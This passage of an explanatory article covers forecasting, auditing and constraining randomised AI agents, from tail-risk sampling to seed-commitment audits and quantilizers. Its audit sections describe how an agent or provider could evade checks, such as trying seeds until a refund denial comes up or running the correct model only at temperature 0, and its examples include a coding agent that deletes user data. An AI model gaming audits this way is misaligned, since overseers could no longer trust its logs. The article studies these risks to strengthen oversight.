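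Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling. In practice, a model could give the same instructions in many other words. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword. Its average error was a factor of only about 1.5, but sampling took much more computation.

With only ten scores, an unusual set of test queries can tilt the line and skew the forecasts. The test may also lack queries extreme enough to reach the point where the straight-line pattern begins. The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but adversaries have a strong incentive to change that distribution.

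A hidden trigger would be especially hard to forecast. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model misbehave. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of not including the phrase, and the line would then give no sign of the problem. Over 100,000 queries, the chance that the phrase appears at least once is 86%.

### Measuring a one-in-10,000 chance with 500 samples

Forecasts of this kind need the probability of a bad answer to each query, which may be too small to measure by ordinary sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate it using a form of importance sampling. They change the internal activations of a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, sample from that copy, and then correct for the change.

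Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe copy gives one half the time. Each harmful answer from the copy counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of an answer. About 250 of 500 samples from the copy will be harmful, so the estimated rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. If the tester took 500 samples from the original model instead, she would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers. In practice, she weights each answer separately, by the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the copy would.

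The results generally matched estimates from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The ordinary samples also showed that a single answer can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its top-rated token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

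The probabilities were very sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways, none of them intended to get around the safety training. For one request to Phi-4, the most effective rewrite raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An overseer who measured only the original wording, however precisely, would have badly underestimated the risk.

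Estimates across many wordings were more useful. The researchers used 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, the split was random, so rewrites of the same request could be in both groups. Predicting the response to new kinds of request would be harder.

The method requires access to the model's weights, which most outside overseers don't have. It also relies on another model to recognise harmful answers, and that model makes mistakes. If the unsafe copy rarely produces a kind of harm that the original can produce, a few hundred samples will probably miss it. The experiments covered single answers from models that don't reason before replying. Predicting an agent that takes hundreds of steps would also require a model of how its users and tools respond.

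### Training an agent to be predictable

Instead of getting better at forecasting an agent, a developer can train the agent to be easier to forecast. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, train agents to maximise

reward − k × entropy rate.

The entropy rate is the average uncertainty per step about the next state, for an observer who knows the current state and how the agent chooses. If the reward is also averaged per step, the agent will give up as much as k points of reward to lower the entropy rate by one unit.

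Some deterministic policy always achieves the lowest possible entropy rate. If two actions lead with certainty to different states, an agent that always takes the same action creates no uncertainty about the next state, while one that chooses by tossing a fair coin creates one bit. Randomising between actions can never make the next state less uncertain than it is, on average, under the individual actions.

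The true entropy rate is difficult to calculate during training because it changes whenever the agent's choice probabilities change. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore use a substitute, which penalises the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the action is known. This pushes the agent away from unpredictable surroundings but does not directly penalise its own randomness. In a deterministic environment, the penalty is zero even if the agent chooses at random. A deterministic policy that minimises the substitute also minimises the true entropy rate, but a randomising policy that minimises it may not.

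In a simulated motorway, agents earned reward for driving fast and lost it for collisions. Agents with k = 1 drove about 10% slower than agents trained with a standard method, and stopped overtaking. They earned about 9% less reward per step, but their drives lasted longer, so their average total reward was 11% higher. The typical squared error in predicting the next state fell by nearly half.

On a roundabout, the penalty had the opposite effect on speed. The agents drove through at a constant high speed because the roundabout was the main source of uncertainty, and they could reduce it by leaving quickly.

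How much an agent loses by being predictable depends on the task. The coding agent from the first section would gain by always choosing the clean fix, as long as it had the values right. A Row who always played the same action in the lopsided game would lose the whole value of the game, 0.9 a round, if Column noticed. Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding uncertainty can prevent agents from learning the best behaviour, and they don't recommend it for every application.

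### Why a deterministic agent can still be hard to predict

A deterministic agent has zero entropy only for someone who knows its rule and everything the rule depends on. If its action depends on 20 yes-or-no facts about its situation, there are over a million possible combinations, and 10,000 tests would cover less than 1% of them. The overseer has to guess the rest from patterns, which may be unreliable if small changes in wording can change the action. Repeating a test gives the same result, so n in the 3/n bound has to count different situations, drawn at random from those the agent will meet.

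The rule may also depend on something she can't see, such as the agent's memory. In the fictitious play example, Row never randomised, but it played Down for 112 rounds and then switched to Up. Someone who didn't know that Row was counting Column's past moves would have had no warning.

Even the frequency of an action can be harder to predict for a deterministic agent than for a randomising one. A support agent that denies each refund with a 1.9% probability, whatever the request, will deny about 1.9% of any large batch. Another agent might deny refunds on gift orders and approve the rest. If 1.9% of the test orders were gifts, the two agents would have the same denial rate in testing. But if gifts made up 20% of requests in January, the second agent's denial rate would be about ten times its rate in testing.

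## What do noisy choices reveal about an agent's aims?

An overseer can forecast how often an agent will take an action without knowing its aims, but if she knows them, she can also make a reasonable guess about situations she has never tested. The choices of an agent that follows the logit rule reveal something about its aims, because how often it takes an action depends on how much the action is worth to it.

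### Working backwards from frequencies

Suppose an agent faces the same choice many times and picks the first option 80% of the time. Under the logit rule, the ratio of two probabilities is exp(λ × the payoff gap), so

λ × payoff gap = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

The choice frequencies determine only the product of λ and the gap in value between the options. A gap of 1 point with λ = 1.39 gives an 80/20 split, and so does a gap of 0.1 points with λ = 13.9. The overseer therefore can't tell a sloppy agent with a clear preference from a precise agent that is almost indifferent, however many choices she watches.

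She can separate them by changing a payoff by a known amount. Suppose she adds 0.5 points to the second option. The sloppy agent still prefers the first option by 0.5 points and picks it 67% of the time. The precise agent now prefers the second by 0.4 points and picks the first only 0.4% of the time. In general, λ is the change in ln(P₁/P₂) divided by the change in the payoff gap. This works only if the agent takes the bonus at face value. An engineer who wrote a program's reward function may know that the program does, but someone who promises points to a language model in a prompt doesn't know whether the model does.

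If the observer already knows the payoffs, one set of frequencies is enough to work out λ. In the lopsided game, suppose Row plays Up 38.7% of the time and Column plays Left 5.4% of the time. Up then earns Row 0.46 points less than Down on average, and ln(0.387/0.613) is −0.46, so Row's λ is 1.

When the data cover many different decisions, researchers usually choose the λ that makes the observed choices most probable. For the logit rule, this λ makes the predicted average payoff equal the average payoff of the actions the agent took. The estimate can still be rough after 100 choices. If the agent splits them 80/20 between two actions whose payoffs are known to differ by 1 point, a 95% interval for λ runs from about 0.9 to 1.9.

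### What a deterministic agent hides

The coding agent from the first section valued a clean fix at 10, a clumsy fix at 9 and deleting the user's data at 0. If it always took the action it valued most, an overseer would see only clean fixes. She would learn that it prefers them, but not whether deletion was a close second.

She learns more if the agent follows the logit rule. Suppose she watches 1,000 runs and sees 800 clean fixes, 200 clumsy ones and no deletions. The gap between a clean fix and a clumsy one is (ln 4)/λ, or about 1.4/λ. By the 3/n bound, the chance of a deletion is probably below 0.3%, so the gap between a clean fix and a deletion is at least ln(0.8/0.003)/λ, or about 5.6/λ. The unknown λ cancels when she compares the gaps, so the second is at least four times the first. The true ratio is ten, but she would need millions of runs, or access to the agent's probabilities, to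 learn that.

Some kinds of randomness are not informative in this way. The epsilon-greedy version of the agent makes clumsy fixes and deletes data equally often, so its mistakes don't reveal which is worse.

The strength of an agent's preference can also indicate the strength of its evidence. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (Huang, Xia and Kong, 2026) compares two kinds of stock adviser. Each gets a private signal that makes buying look either slightly bad (worth −0.2) or terrible (−1). Mia always takes the better action, so she says "sell" after either signal. John follows the logit rule with λ = 2.5 and says "buy" 27% of the time after the milder signal but less than 1% of the time after the worse one.

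One Mia is a better adviser than one John, earning 0.5 on average compared with 0.43. But a second Mia adds nothing, while a team of Johns can earn 0.51 if the client combines their advice correctly. The example's numbers imply that about 27% of Johns say "buy" before a rise and 14% before a fall, so a client who asked a hundred of them could usually tell which was coming.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave GPT-4o-mini 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions. Temperature 0 did slightly better than higher temperatures when the model answered each question once, but higher temperatures did better when a vote among three or five answers decided the final one.

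### Can noise explain any behaviour?

Haile and colleagues showed that QRE can fit any behaviour in a single game if the shocks are unrestricted. In an earlier version of their paper, they called the theory's ability to fit data, as researchers typically measure it, "uninformative". For the same reason, an observer who can choose any error distribution could describe an agent that usually deletes data as one that wants to keep it but usually errs.

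Goeree and colleagues responded in 2005 with regular QRE, which places conditions directly on the choice probabilities. Every action must have some chance of being chosen, and the probabilities must change smoothly with payoffs. An action must become more likely when its payoff rises, and actions with higher payoffs must be more likely than those with lower payoffs.

These conditions rule out most behaviour in the lopsided game. Row must play Up more than half the time if Column plays Left more than 10% of the time, and less than half if Column plays it less. Column must play Left less than half the time if Row plays Up more than 10% of the time, and more than half if Row plays it less. Leaving aside exact ties, only two regions satisfy both rules:

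- Up between 10% and 50%, with Left below 10%
- Up above 50%, with Left between 10% and 50%

Together they cover 24% of all possible combinations. For example, if Row plays Up 90% of the time and Column plays Left 5% of the time, their behaviour is outside both. Real people's behaviour can also fall outside what a model allows. *S Equilibrium* (2023) describes one game in which logit QRE matches people's average choices perfectly and another in which no regular QRE can fit them.

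Comparing several games gives a stronger test. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, allow any distribution of shocks but require it to stay the same when the payoffs change. If the expected payoffs change from u to u′ and the probabilities from P to P′, then

Σ (u′(a) − u(a)) × (P′(a) − P(a)) ≥ 0.

With two actions, this means that an action can't become rarer when its advantage grows. With more actions, further conditions apply to longer sequences of games. In an experiment with variants of matching pennies, Melo and colleagues rejected QRE when they pooled all players' choices, but couldn't reject it for more than half of the individual players. Pooled choices can violate QRE even if each player follows it in their own way. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, report that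 rejections become more common when the test also assumes logistic errors, risk neutrality and identical players.

All these tests require the observer to know the payoffs. If she is trying to infer them, she can conclude from regularity only that the more frequent action is the better one. To measure how much better, she has to assume an error distribution. Suppose an agent picks one inferior option 20% of the time and another once in a million, each time against the same good option. Under the logit rule, the payoff gap for the second option is ten times the gap for the first. Under the probit rule, which assumes normally distributed shocks, it is less than six times.

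The observer also has to decide what counts as one action. If 1,024 mediocre fixes are together as likely as the clean fix, an observer who records them all as "other" will conclude that "other" is worth as much as the clean fix. A language model can word the same action in many ways, so this mistake is easy to make. The logit rule also treats the errors for similar actions as unrelated. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent and identically distributed, because that assumption can lead to predictions far from observed behaviour.

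### Precision and temperature in language models

Huang and colleagues also estimated λ for GPT-4o-mini, using a task with known payoffs. The model saw a ball drawn from one of two boxes and had to guess which box it came from. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that each guess is right. The researchers ran 400 versions of the task 20 times each at three temperatures, and fitted a logit curve to the share of guesses for the left box.

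| Temperature | Estimated λ |
|---|---|
| 0 | close to infinity |
| 0.5 | 13.25 |
| 1 | 8.93 |

The estimated λ falls as the temperature rises, as expected if the model's token scores reflected expected payoffs. But if the scores were exactly proportional to payoffs, doubling the temperature would halve λ, and here it fell by only a third. The method would also hide a preference for the left box, because the researchers added a mirror image of every result with the boxes swapped, which forces the curve through 50% when both boxes are equally likely.

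This experiment held the model fixed and varied the temperature. Most studies vary the model and hold the temperature fixed, so their estimates of λ mix what the model prefers with how the software samples from it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) report this problem with their own data in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, which corrects a version they released in March 2026. They collected 1,855 games between seven models, all at temperature 1, and conclude that separating the two influences would require token-level scores. They also tried four temperatures with Claude Haiku 4.5 in a bluffing game. Its bluff rate varied between 50% and 65% with no clear trend, but ten games per temperature were too few to show whether temperature affects bluffing.

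In the bluffing game, each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. Fitting QRE gave an estimated λ of 0.53 for Claude Haiku and 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. These estimates don't show that GPT-4o-mini is twice as rational, because the fit used a payoff formula that differed from the game's real payoffs, and a simpler model with a constant bluffing rate did better. On new data, the simpler model gave GPT-4o-mini's actual choices an average probability of about 70%, compared with 50% for QRE, which is no better than a coin toss.

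### When the observer assumes the wrong aims

In the audit's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the six models with usable data cooperated in 85–99.5% of rounds, yet the estimated λ for each was zero, which would mean choosing at random. The payoff formula mostly favoured defection, so cooperating earned less than random choices would have. The fit didn't allow negative values of λ, so the closest it could get was zero. Because the researchers had assumed the wrong aim, a strong, consistent preference looked like pure noise.

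The same problem affects attempts to measure how deeply models reason. *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on 13 games, running each game 30 times at temperature 1. It fitted truncated quantal response equilibrium (QRE). *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, describes this as a version of QRE whose players underestimate how sharply others respond to payoffs. In Jia and colleagues' version, level-0 players choose at random, and higher-level players respond to those below them. A level-k player has precision λ = γk, where γ depends on the game. The levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, and Jia and colleagues interpret τ as reasoning depth.

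The estimates of τ varied greatly between games. OpenAI's o1 scored 4.7 in the basic competitive game but 0.14 in the basic mixed-motive game, a category that includes the prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.08 and 2.7, respectively. It seems unlikely that o1 reasoned deeply in one simple game and hardly at all in another, so its low score might instead mean that it gave some weight to the other player's payoff, which the fit doesn't allow for. The data are also limited. In a symmetric game with two actions, 30 runs give a single frequency, which many combinations of τ and γ can produce.

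An aim inferred from one prompt may not hold under another. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun reworded the rules of the bluffing game, GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate with low secret numbers rose from 8% to about 66%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. Only the original rules used the word "bluff", which may have lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate.

Sometimes the game software produces the recorded choices, not the model. The software gave each model 1,024 tokens per answer, and Kimi K2 often used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the software recorded an empty answer as a defection. The first version of the paper reported a λ of 1.10 for Kimi K2 in that game, but 78% of its recorded moves were empty answers.

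### One noisy agent or several kinds of agent?

An observer who fits one λ to a mixed group treats the differences between agents as noise in each agent's choices. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) looked for such differences by testing 360 combinations of model size, temperature, numerical precision, training and prompt wording in the Qwen 2.5 family. In one game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 should choose 33, someone who expects others to choose 33 should choose 22, and so on.

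People's guesses cluster around several of these levels of reasoning. Each model mostly guessed one or two numbers, and a higher temperature only spread its guesses around them. Pooling different configurations raised a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, closer to the 0.200 for people. In a second game, about contributing to a shared fund, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every size. Teo concludes that these models pick a level of reasoning to suit the type of game and don't revise it as they play.

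The level an observer infers depends on where she thinks the reasoning started. The largest Qwen model chose 44.44 at every temperature. An observer who starts from 50, as Teo does, would count that as less than one step of reasoning. But 44.44 is two thirds of two thirds of 100, the highest allowed number, so a model that started there would have taken two steps.

### Agents that share a model

Logit QRE assumes that players randomise independently, so the probability of any combination of actions is the product of the players' separate probabilities. That assumption is doubtful for agents built on the same model. Suppose a coding agent introduces a security flaw in 5% of tasks, and a second copy that reviews the code would fail to catch a flaw in 5% of tasks. If their errors are independent, a flaw gets through in one task in 400. If both tend to fail on the same tasks, it could be as many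 as one in 20.

Copies of an agent can agree more often than their overall choice rates suggest, even if they don't communicate or share a seed. Suppose two copies each have to choose one of two file names. In half of all tasks, the wording makes each copy choose the first name with probability 95%, and in the other half, with probability 5%. Within any one task, their draws are independent. Over all tasks, each copy chooses each name half the time, but the two copies agree 90.5% of the time, rather than the 50% an observer would expect if they assumed the choices were independent.

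*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) proposes a version of QRE that gives the probability of each combination of actions directly, so players' choices can be correlated. A hypothetical mediator draws a combination and privately tells each player their part. In an ordinary correlated equilibrium, no player can gain on average by disobeying. Correlated QRE allows gains up to a limit, called the slack, which can differ for each player and action. Each gain is weighted by how often the player receives that instruction. The predicted distribution is the one with the highest entropy within these limits.

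In the effort game where high effort subtracts 0.4 from a player's payoff, zero slack gives a 32% chance that both players choose low effort, a 25% chance that both choose high and a 21% chance of each mismatch. If each player chose low effort just as often but independently of the other, both would choose it only 28% of the time. Once every slack reaches 0.05, all four combinations are equally likely.

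Zhao and colleagues collected 201,600 one-shot decisions from six OpenAI models in twelve games with two actions per player. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each theory's best fit was from the observed frequencies.

| Players | Correlated QRE | Logit QRE |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Two AI agents | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| Human and AI agent | 0.100 | 0.089 |

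Correlated QRE fitted the AI pairs only 3% better than logit QRE, and both theories fitted them far worse than they fitted people. Logit QRE fitted the mixed pairs better, but the researchers had constructed these pairs by multiplying separate human and AI frequencies, so the two players' choices were independent by design. Correlated QRE fitted better in 111 of 147 comparisons in games with more actions, and in all 56 comparisons in a three-player game.

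In these comparisons, Zhao and colleagues scored both theories on the same data they had used to fit them, which favours the more flexible theory. In a game where two agents have two actions each, correlated QRE has four adjustable slacks and logit QRE has one parameter, while the frequencies of the four action combinations contain only three independent numbers. Correlated QRE's better fit could therefore come from its extra parameters rather than from real dependence between the agents.

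Correlated QRE also can't represent the two copies choosing file names. Suppose each copy picks one of two names and gets 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. When all four combinations are equally likely, neither copy can gain by disobeying its recommendation, and no distribution has higher entropy. The theory therefore predicts 50% agreement at any slack, because it bases correlation on the payoffs and not on what the copies have in common. An overseer has to run copies of a model on the same tasks to find out how often they make the same mistake.

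## How can a random choice be audited afterwards?

Suppose the customer-support agent from the first section denies a refund and the customer complains. The log shows the denial, which had a 1.9% chance at temperature 1. An honest draw could have produced it, since an honest draw can produce any action with a probability above zero. But an employee could also have overridden the agent, or software could have repeated the draw until a denial came up, and a log of actions can't show which of these happened.

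Checking the total number of denials catches only some problems. In 10,000 disputes the auditor should find about 190 denials, and 400 would clearly indicate that something is wrong. But a dishonest company could keep the total at 190 and choose which customers to deny.

### Repeating a single draw

The auditor can check a single decision if she has the probabilities and the seed. Suppose an agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and its pseudorandom generator produces 0.83. As in the refund example, each action gets a range of numbers: 0 to 0.7 for the first, 0.7 to 0.9 for the second and 0.9 to 1 for the third. The agent should therefore take the second action. Anyone who runs the same generator from the same seed will also get 0.83, and will know the log is wrong if it shows the third action.

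The operator has to fix the order of the actions in advance. Reversing the order would make the first action cover the numbers from 0.3 to 1, so 0.83 would select it instead. The operator also has to fix beforehand which number in the generator's output belongs to which decision. Otherwise, it could skip ahead to a number that gives the action it wants.

### Hiding the seed until later

If a patrol published its seed, a smuggler could calculate the schedule. The operator can instead publish a commitment, which fixes the seed without revealing it. A common commitment is the seed's hash, a short string that a cryptographic hash function calculates from the seed. Anyone with the seed can calculate its hash, but nobody has a practical way to recover a long random seed from its hash or to find a second seed with the same hash.

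Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) and Pendleton (2012), in *a crypto grab bag*, quote an example by the computer scientist Ed Felten, in which an airport checkpoint picks travellers to search. It works roughly like this:

1. Before opening, the agency picks a secret random value R and publishes a commitment to it. Travellers can't work out R, and the agency can't change it later.
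2. A second random value, Q, becomes public. Because Q comes after the commitment, the agency can't choose R to suit it.
3. The agency adds R and Q to get the day's key, and applies a published rule to the key and each traveller's name. Staff can't swap one traveller's result for another's.
4. At the end of the day, the agency reveals R. Travellers check it against the commitment, add Q and rerun the rule on their own names.

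An AI agent's operator could do the same, using the details of the request in place of the traveller's name and revealing R only to an auditor. *Sable* (2026), a system for proving that a language model produced a given output, derives its sampling seed from a hash of items including the model's weights, the input and the sampling policy, so changing any of them changes the draws.

The auditor must treat a refusal to reveal R as a failed audit, because otherwise the operator could claim to have lost any inconvenient seed. The scheme also hides the draws only from outsiders, since the agency knows the key all day and could warn a friend not to fly.

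### What happens if the agent picks its own seed?

An agent that picks its own seed after seeing the request can produce almost any action and still pass the audit. To deny a particular refund, it can try seeds until one produces a denial. This takes about 52 attempts on average, which a computer can make in a fraction of a second. The agent then commits to that seed, and the replay matches.

Educated Guesswork gives three requirements for a seed: people can verify it, nobody can predict it, and nobody who might cheat controls it. The Internet Engineering Task Force meets them by using lottery results or the last digits of stock prices to select volunteers for its nominating committee. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) reports that the organisers must publish the list of candidates before those numbers exist. A lottery result alone wouldn't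 work for scheduling a patrol, because smugglers can read it too. Combining it with a committed secret, as in Felten's example, keeps the schedule hidden.

Revealing a long-running agent's seed to audit last week's draws also exposes next week's draws. The agent could switch to a new seed after each audit, but it might then choose the seeds strategically. Backes, Druschel and colleagues (2017), in *CSAR*, solve this with a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. The parties first generate a starting seed with a joint coin toss, so no one controls it. The operator also publishes the product of two secret primes.

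Suppose the product of the primes is 55 and the starting seed is 2. The operator repeatedly takes cube roots, which here means finding the number whose cube leaves the previous number as a remainder after division by 55. This gives 18, then 17, then 8, and the operator hashes each one to get a random number. To check the second draw, the auditor receives 17. Its cube is 4,913, which leaves a remainder of 18, and the cube of 18 leaves 2, the agreed seed, so she knows that the first two draws were correct. She could find the next number, 8, by trial and error because 55 is small, but if the product is hundreds of digits long, only someone who knows the primes can take the cube roots. The full method adds further hashing. In tests by Backes and colleagues, generating a random number took less than 20 millionths of a second and checking it took less than 10.

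### Why replays diverge

Replaying a language model's choice also requires reproducing its probabilities. These can change with the number of requests a server processes together (the batch size), which can alter the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. In an example from Thinking Machines, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding loses the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

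A tiny change in the probabilities changes the choice only if the random number falls near a boundary. If the boundary moves from 0.7 to 0.7001, a random number of 0.83 still selects the second action, but 0.70005 now selects the first. This is more likely to happen somewhere in a long answer, because the model makes a random choice for each token. If two runs have a 99% chance of agreeing on each token, a 300-token answer has a 95% chance of at least one difference, and everything the model writes after that may differ too.

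Even at temperature 0, rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

When Thinking Machines changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version of the changed software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists vLLM and SGLang among the programs for running language models that now offer this option.

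Other researchers have tried to make repeatable output faster. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request needed repeatable output, its whole batch had to use the slower software, which cut throughput by 56%. Its alternative generates text the fast way, checks it and redoes any part that fails. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape. Making the arithmetic repeatable isn't enough by itself, because the server's scheduler and cache also determine its inputs (*Vosti*, 2026). Still, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats exact repetition as a solvable engineering problem.

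Agents are also harder to audit because they act on a changing world. Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed can't restore yesterday's web page or database entry. They recommend logging the full text the model received, its output, every tool call and result, and any retries or blocked actions. The auditor can then feed the recorded tool results back to the model instead of calling the tools again. She also needs the same version of the model and a reason to believe nobody has edited the log.

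### Checking draws despite the noise

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measures how far each token is from what a trusted copy of the model would have chosen with the same seed, so the copy doesn't have to repeat the output exactly. It uses vLLM's sampling method, which adds a random draw from an extreme-value distribution to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, as in the derivation of the logit rule.

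Suppose the support agent's scores are 2.5 for a lookup, 1.35 for an escalation, 1.0 for a clarifying question and −1.0 for a denial, and the seed adds shocks of 0.30, 1.46, −0.20 and 0.80, in that order. The totals are 2.80, 2.81, 0.80 and −0.20, so the agent should escalate. If the provider reports a lookup, rounding could explain the mismatch, because the two totals differ by only 0.01. If it reports a denial, the gap is 3.01, which is too large for rounding to explain.

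The verifier runs the provider's whole answer through the trusted model in one pass. This checks each token against the text that came before it in that answer, so one early difference doesn't invalidate the later checks. The verifier then averages the gaps over many tokens, capping very large ones, and compares the average with results from honest runs on various hardware.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. In most honest setups, the provider and verifier chose the same token at least 98% of the time. But a single match is weak evidence that the provider used the right seed, because the two still agreed on 76–85% of tokens with the wrong one. This happens because language models usually give one token nearly all the probability.

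The next table gives results for the hardest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each number is an AUC, the chance that a random batch of tokens from a faulty setup looks worse than a random honest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two of the faults save memory by storing numbers less precisely (quantisation), either in the model's weights or in its cache of the text so far.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
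|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.9993 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The method detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. This figure slightly overstates the method's performance, because AUC also counts thresholds that would wrongly flag many honest providers. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed at most 1% false alarms, the score at 300 tokens fell to 0.977.

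The small temperature change was the hardest to detect. With false alarms limited to 1%, the score was still at chance after 10,000 tokens. Yet the same change would raise the support agent's denial rate from 1.9% to 2.5%. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, detection took only a few thousand tokens. A simpler check ignores the seed and looks at how probable the chosen tokens were. It detected the temperature change on mixed hardware, but a provider with a degraded model can evade it by adjusting the temperature, which didn't work against the seed-based method.

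Unchecked randomness could also carry hidden information, which Karvonen and colleagues suggest that checks against a known seed may help to detect.

A second version of DiFR compares compressed records of the model's internal activations. It detects 4-bit weights from two tokens, but doesn't check the random draw. A provider could write any text, run the correct model on it and submit matching activations.

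### What DiFR cannot check

DiFR is better at judging thousands of tokens than one disputed decision. In honest runs of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in 10,000 had a measurable gap as large as the 3.01 in the refund example, so one that large would be suspicious. But when Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on one type of chip and the verifier on another, more than one honest token in 1,000 had such a gap.

The verifier also needs the model's weights, the exact sampling procedure and the seed. She doesn't need the seed at temperature 0, and Karvonen and colleagues used this to compare five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. Two of those that differed most from the reference were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this kind of check by running the correct model only for requests at temperature 0. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test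 speculative decoding, a common technique that speeds up a model by having a smaller one draft tokens for it to accept or reject.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes cryptographic proofs for customers of closed models, who don't have the weights or, usually, the seed. The provider commits to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule, and later proves that a response is consistent with them without revealing them. The system is designed to catch providers who secretly substitute a cheaper model, so by default it tolerates violations of the sampling rule in just under half of a response's tokens. A provider could easily alter one refund decision without being detected. The system also doesn't stop a provider from trying different values for its own contribution to the seed.

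### Honest draws from a bad distribution

A successful replay shows that an agent followed its probabilities, but those probabilities may still be unacceptable. The epsilon-greedy coding agent from the first section deletes the user's data in 10% of tasks. Even if an auditor could confirm that every deletion resulted from a genuine random draw, the agent would still be unfit for use.

Felten's checkpoint has the same limitation. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* describes a version in which the agency always searches people on a secret list and searches everyone else with 5% probability. Cryptography can let a traveller verify that the agency followed this rule without learning whether she is on the list. It can't show whether the list is fair, so someone with access to it has to judge that.

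Recording an agent's probabilities as well as its actions makes the distribution easier to judge. One record from the coding agent would show the 10% chance of deletion even if the agent chose the clean fix. An auditor who saw only the actions would need about 30 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a deletion.

These records can mislead if a language model reasons before it acts. Suppose that in one of every ten runs, the model concludes that it should delete the data. It then deletes the data with probability 99%, and in the other runs it almost never does. The recorded probability of deletion at the final step is therefore either 99% or close to zero, and every token passes the replay. The auditor can discover the 10% risk only by rerunning the agent many times from the original request with new seeds.

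## Can randomness be trained into an agent to make it safer?

Auditing whether an agent followed its probabilities doesn't make those probabilities safer, so some researchers have tried to design safer ones. One proposal has an agent choose at random from a range of good but ordinary actions, so that it rarely takes a harmful action that ranks highest because of a mistake in its instructions. Another trains an agent to choose at random between running for a short time and a long time, in the hope that it won't resist shutdown.

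### Drawing from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the first kind of agent, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. An agent that maximises a score is safe only if the score covers everything its designers care about.

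A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a mixed strategy that its designers trust. This could be the actions people would take in the same situation, weighted by their likelihood. The quantilizer ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q and draws one of them at random. To approximate this with q = 0.1, an engineer could sample 1,000 actions from the base distribution, keep the 100 with the highest scores and pick one at random. At q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

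*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A random apple is very likely fine, but someone who searches as hard as possible for an extreme one might end up choosing only from bad apples.

Suppose programmers fix a bug cleanly 30% of the time, fix it clumsily 69.9% of the time, and make a change that deletes the user's data 0.1% of the time. As before, these outcomes are really worth 10, 9 and 0, but the agent wrongly scores the deletion at 11. With q = 0.1, the top tenth consists of all the deletions (0.1% of all changes) and some of the clean fixes (9.9%), so the agent deletes the data 1% of the time.

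| | Deletes the data | Clean fix | Clumsy fix | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 1) | 0.1% | 30% | 69.9% | 9.29 |
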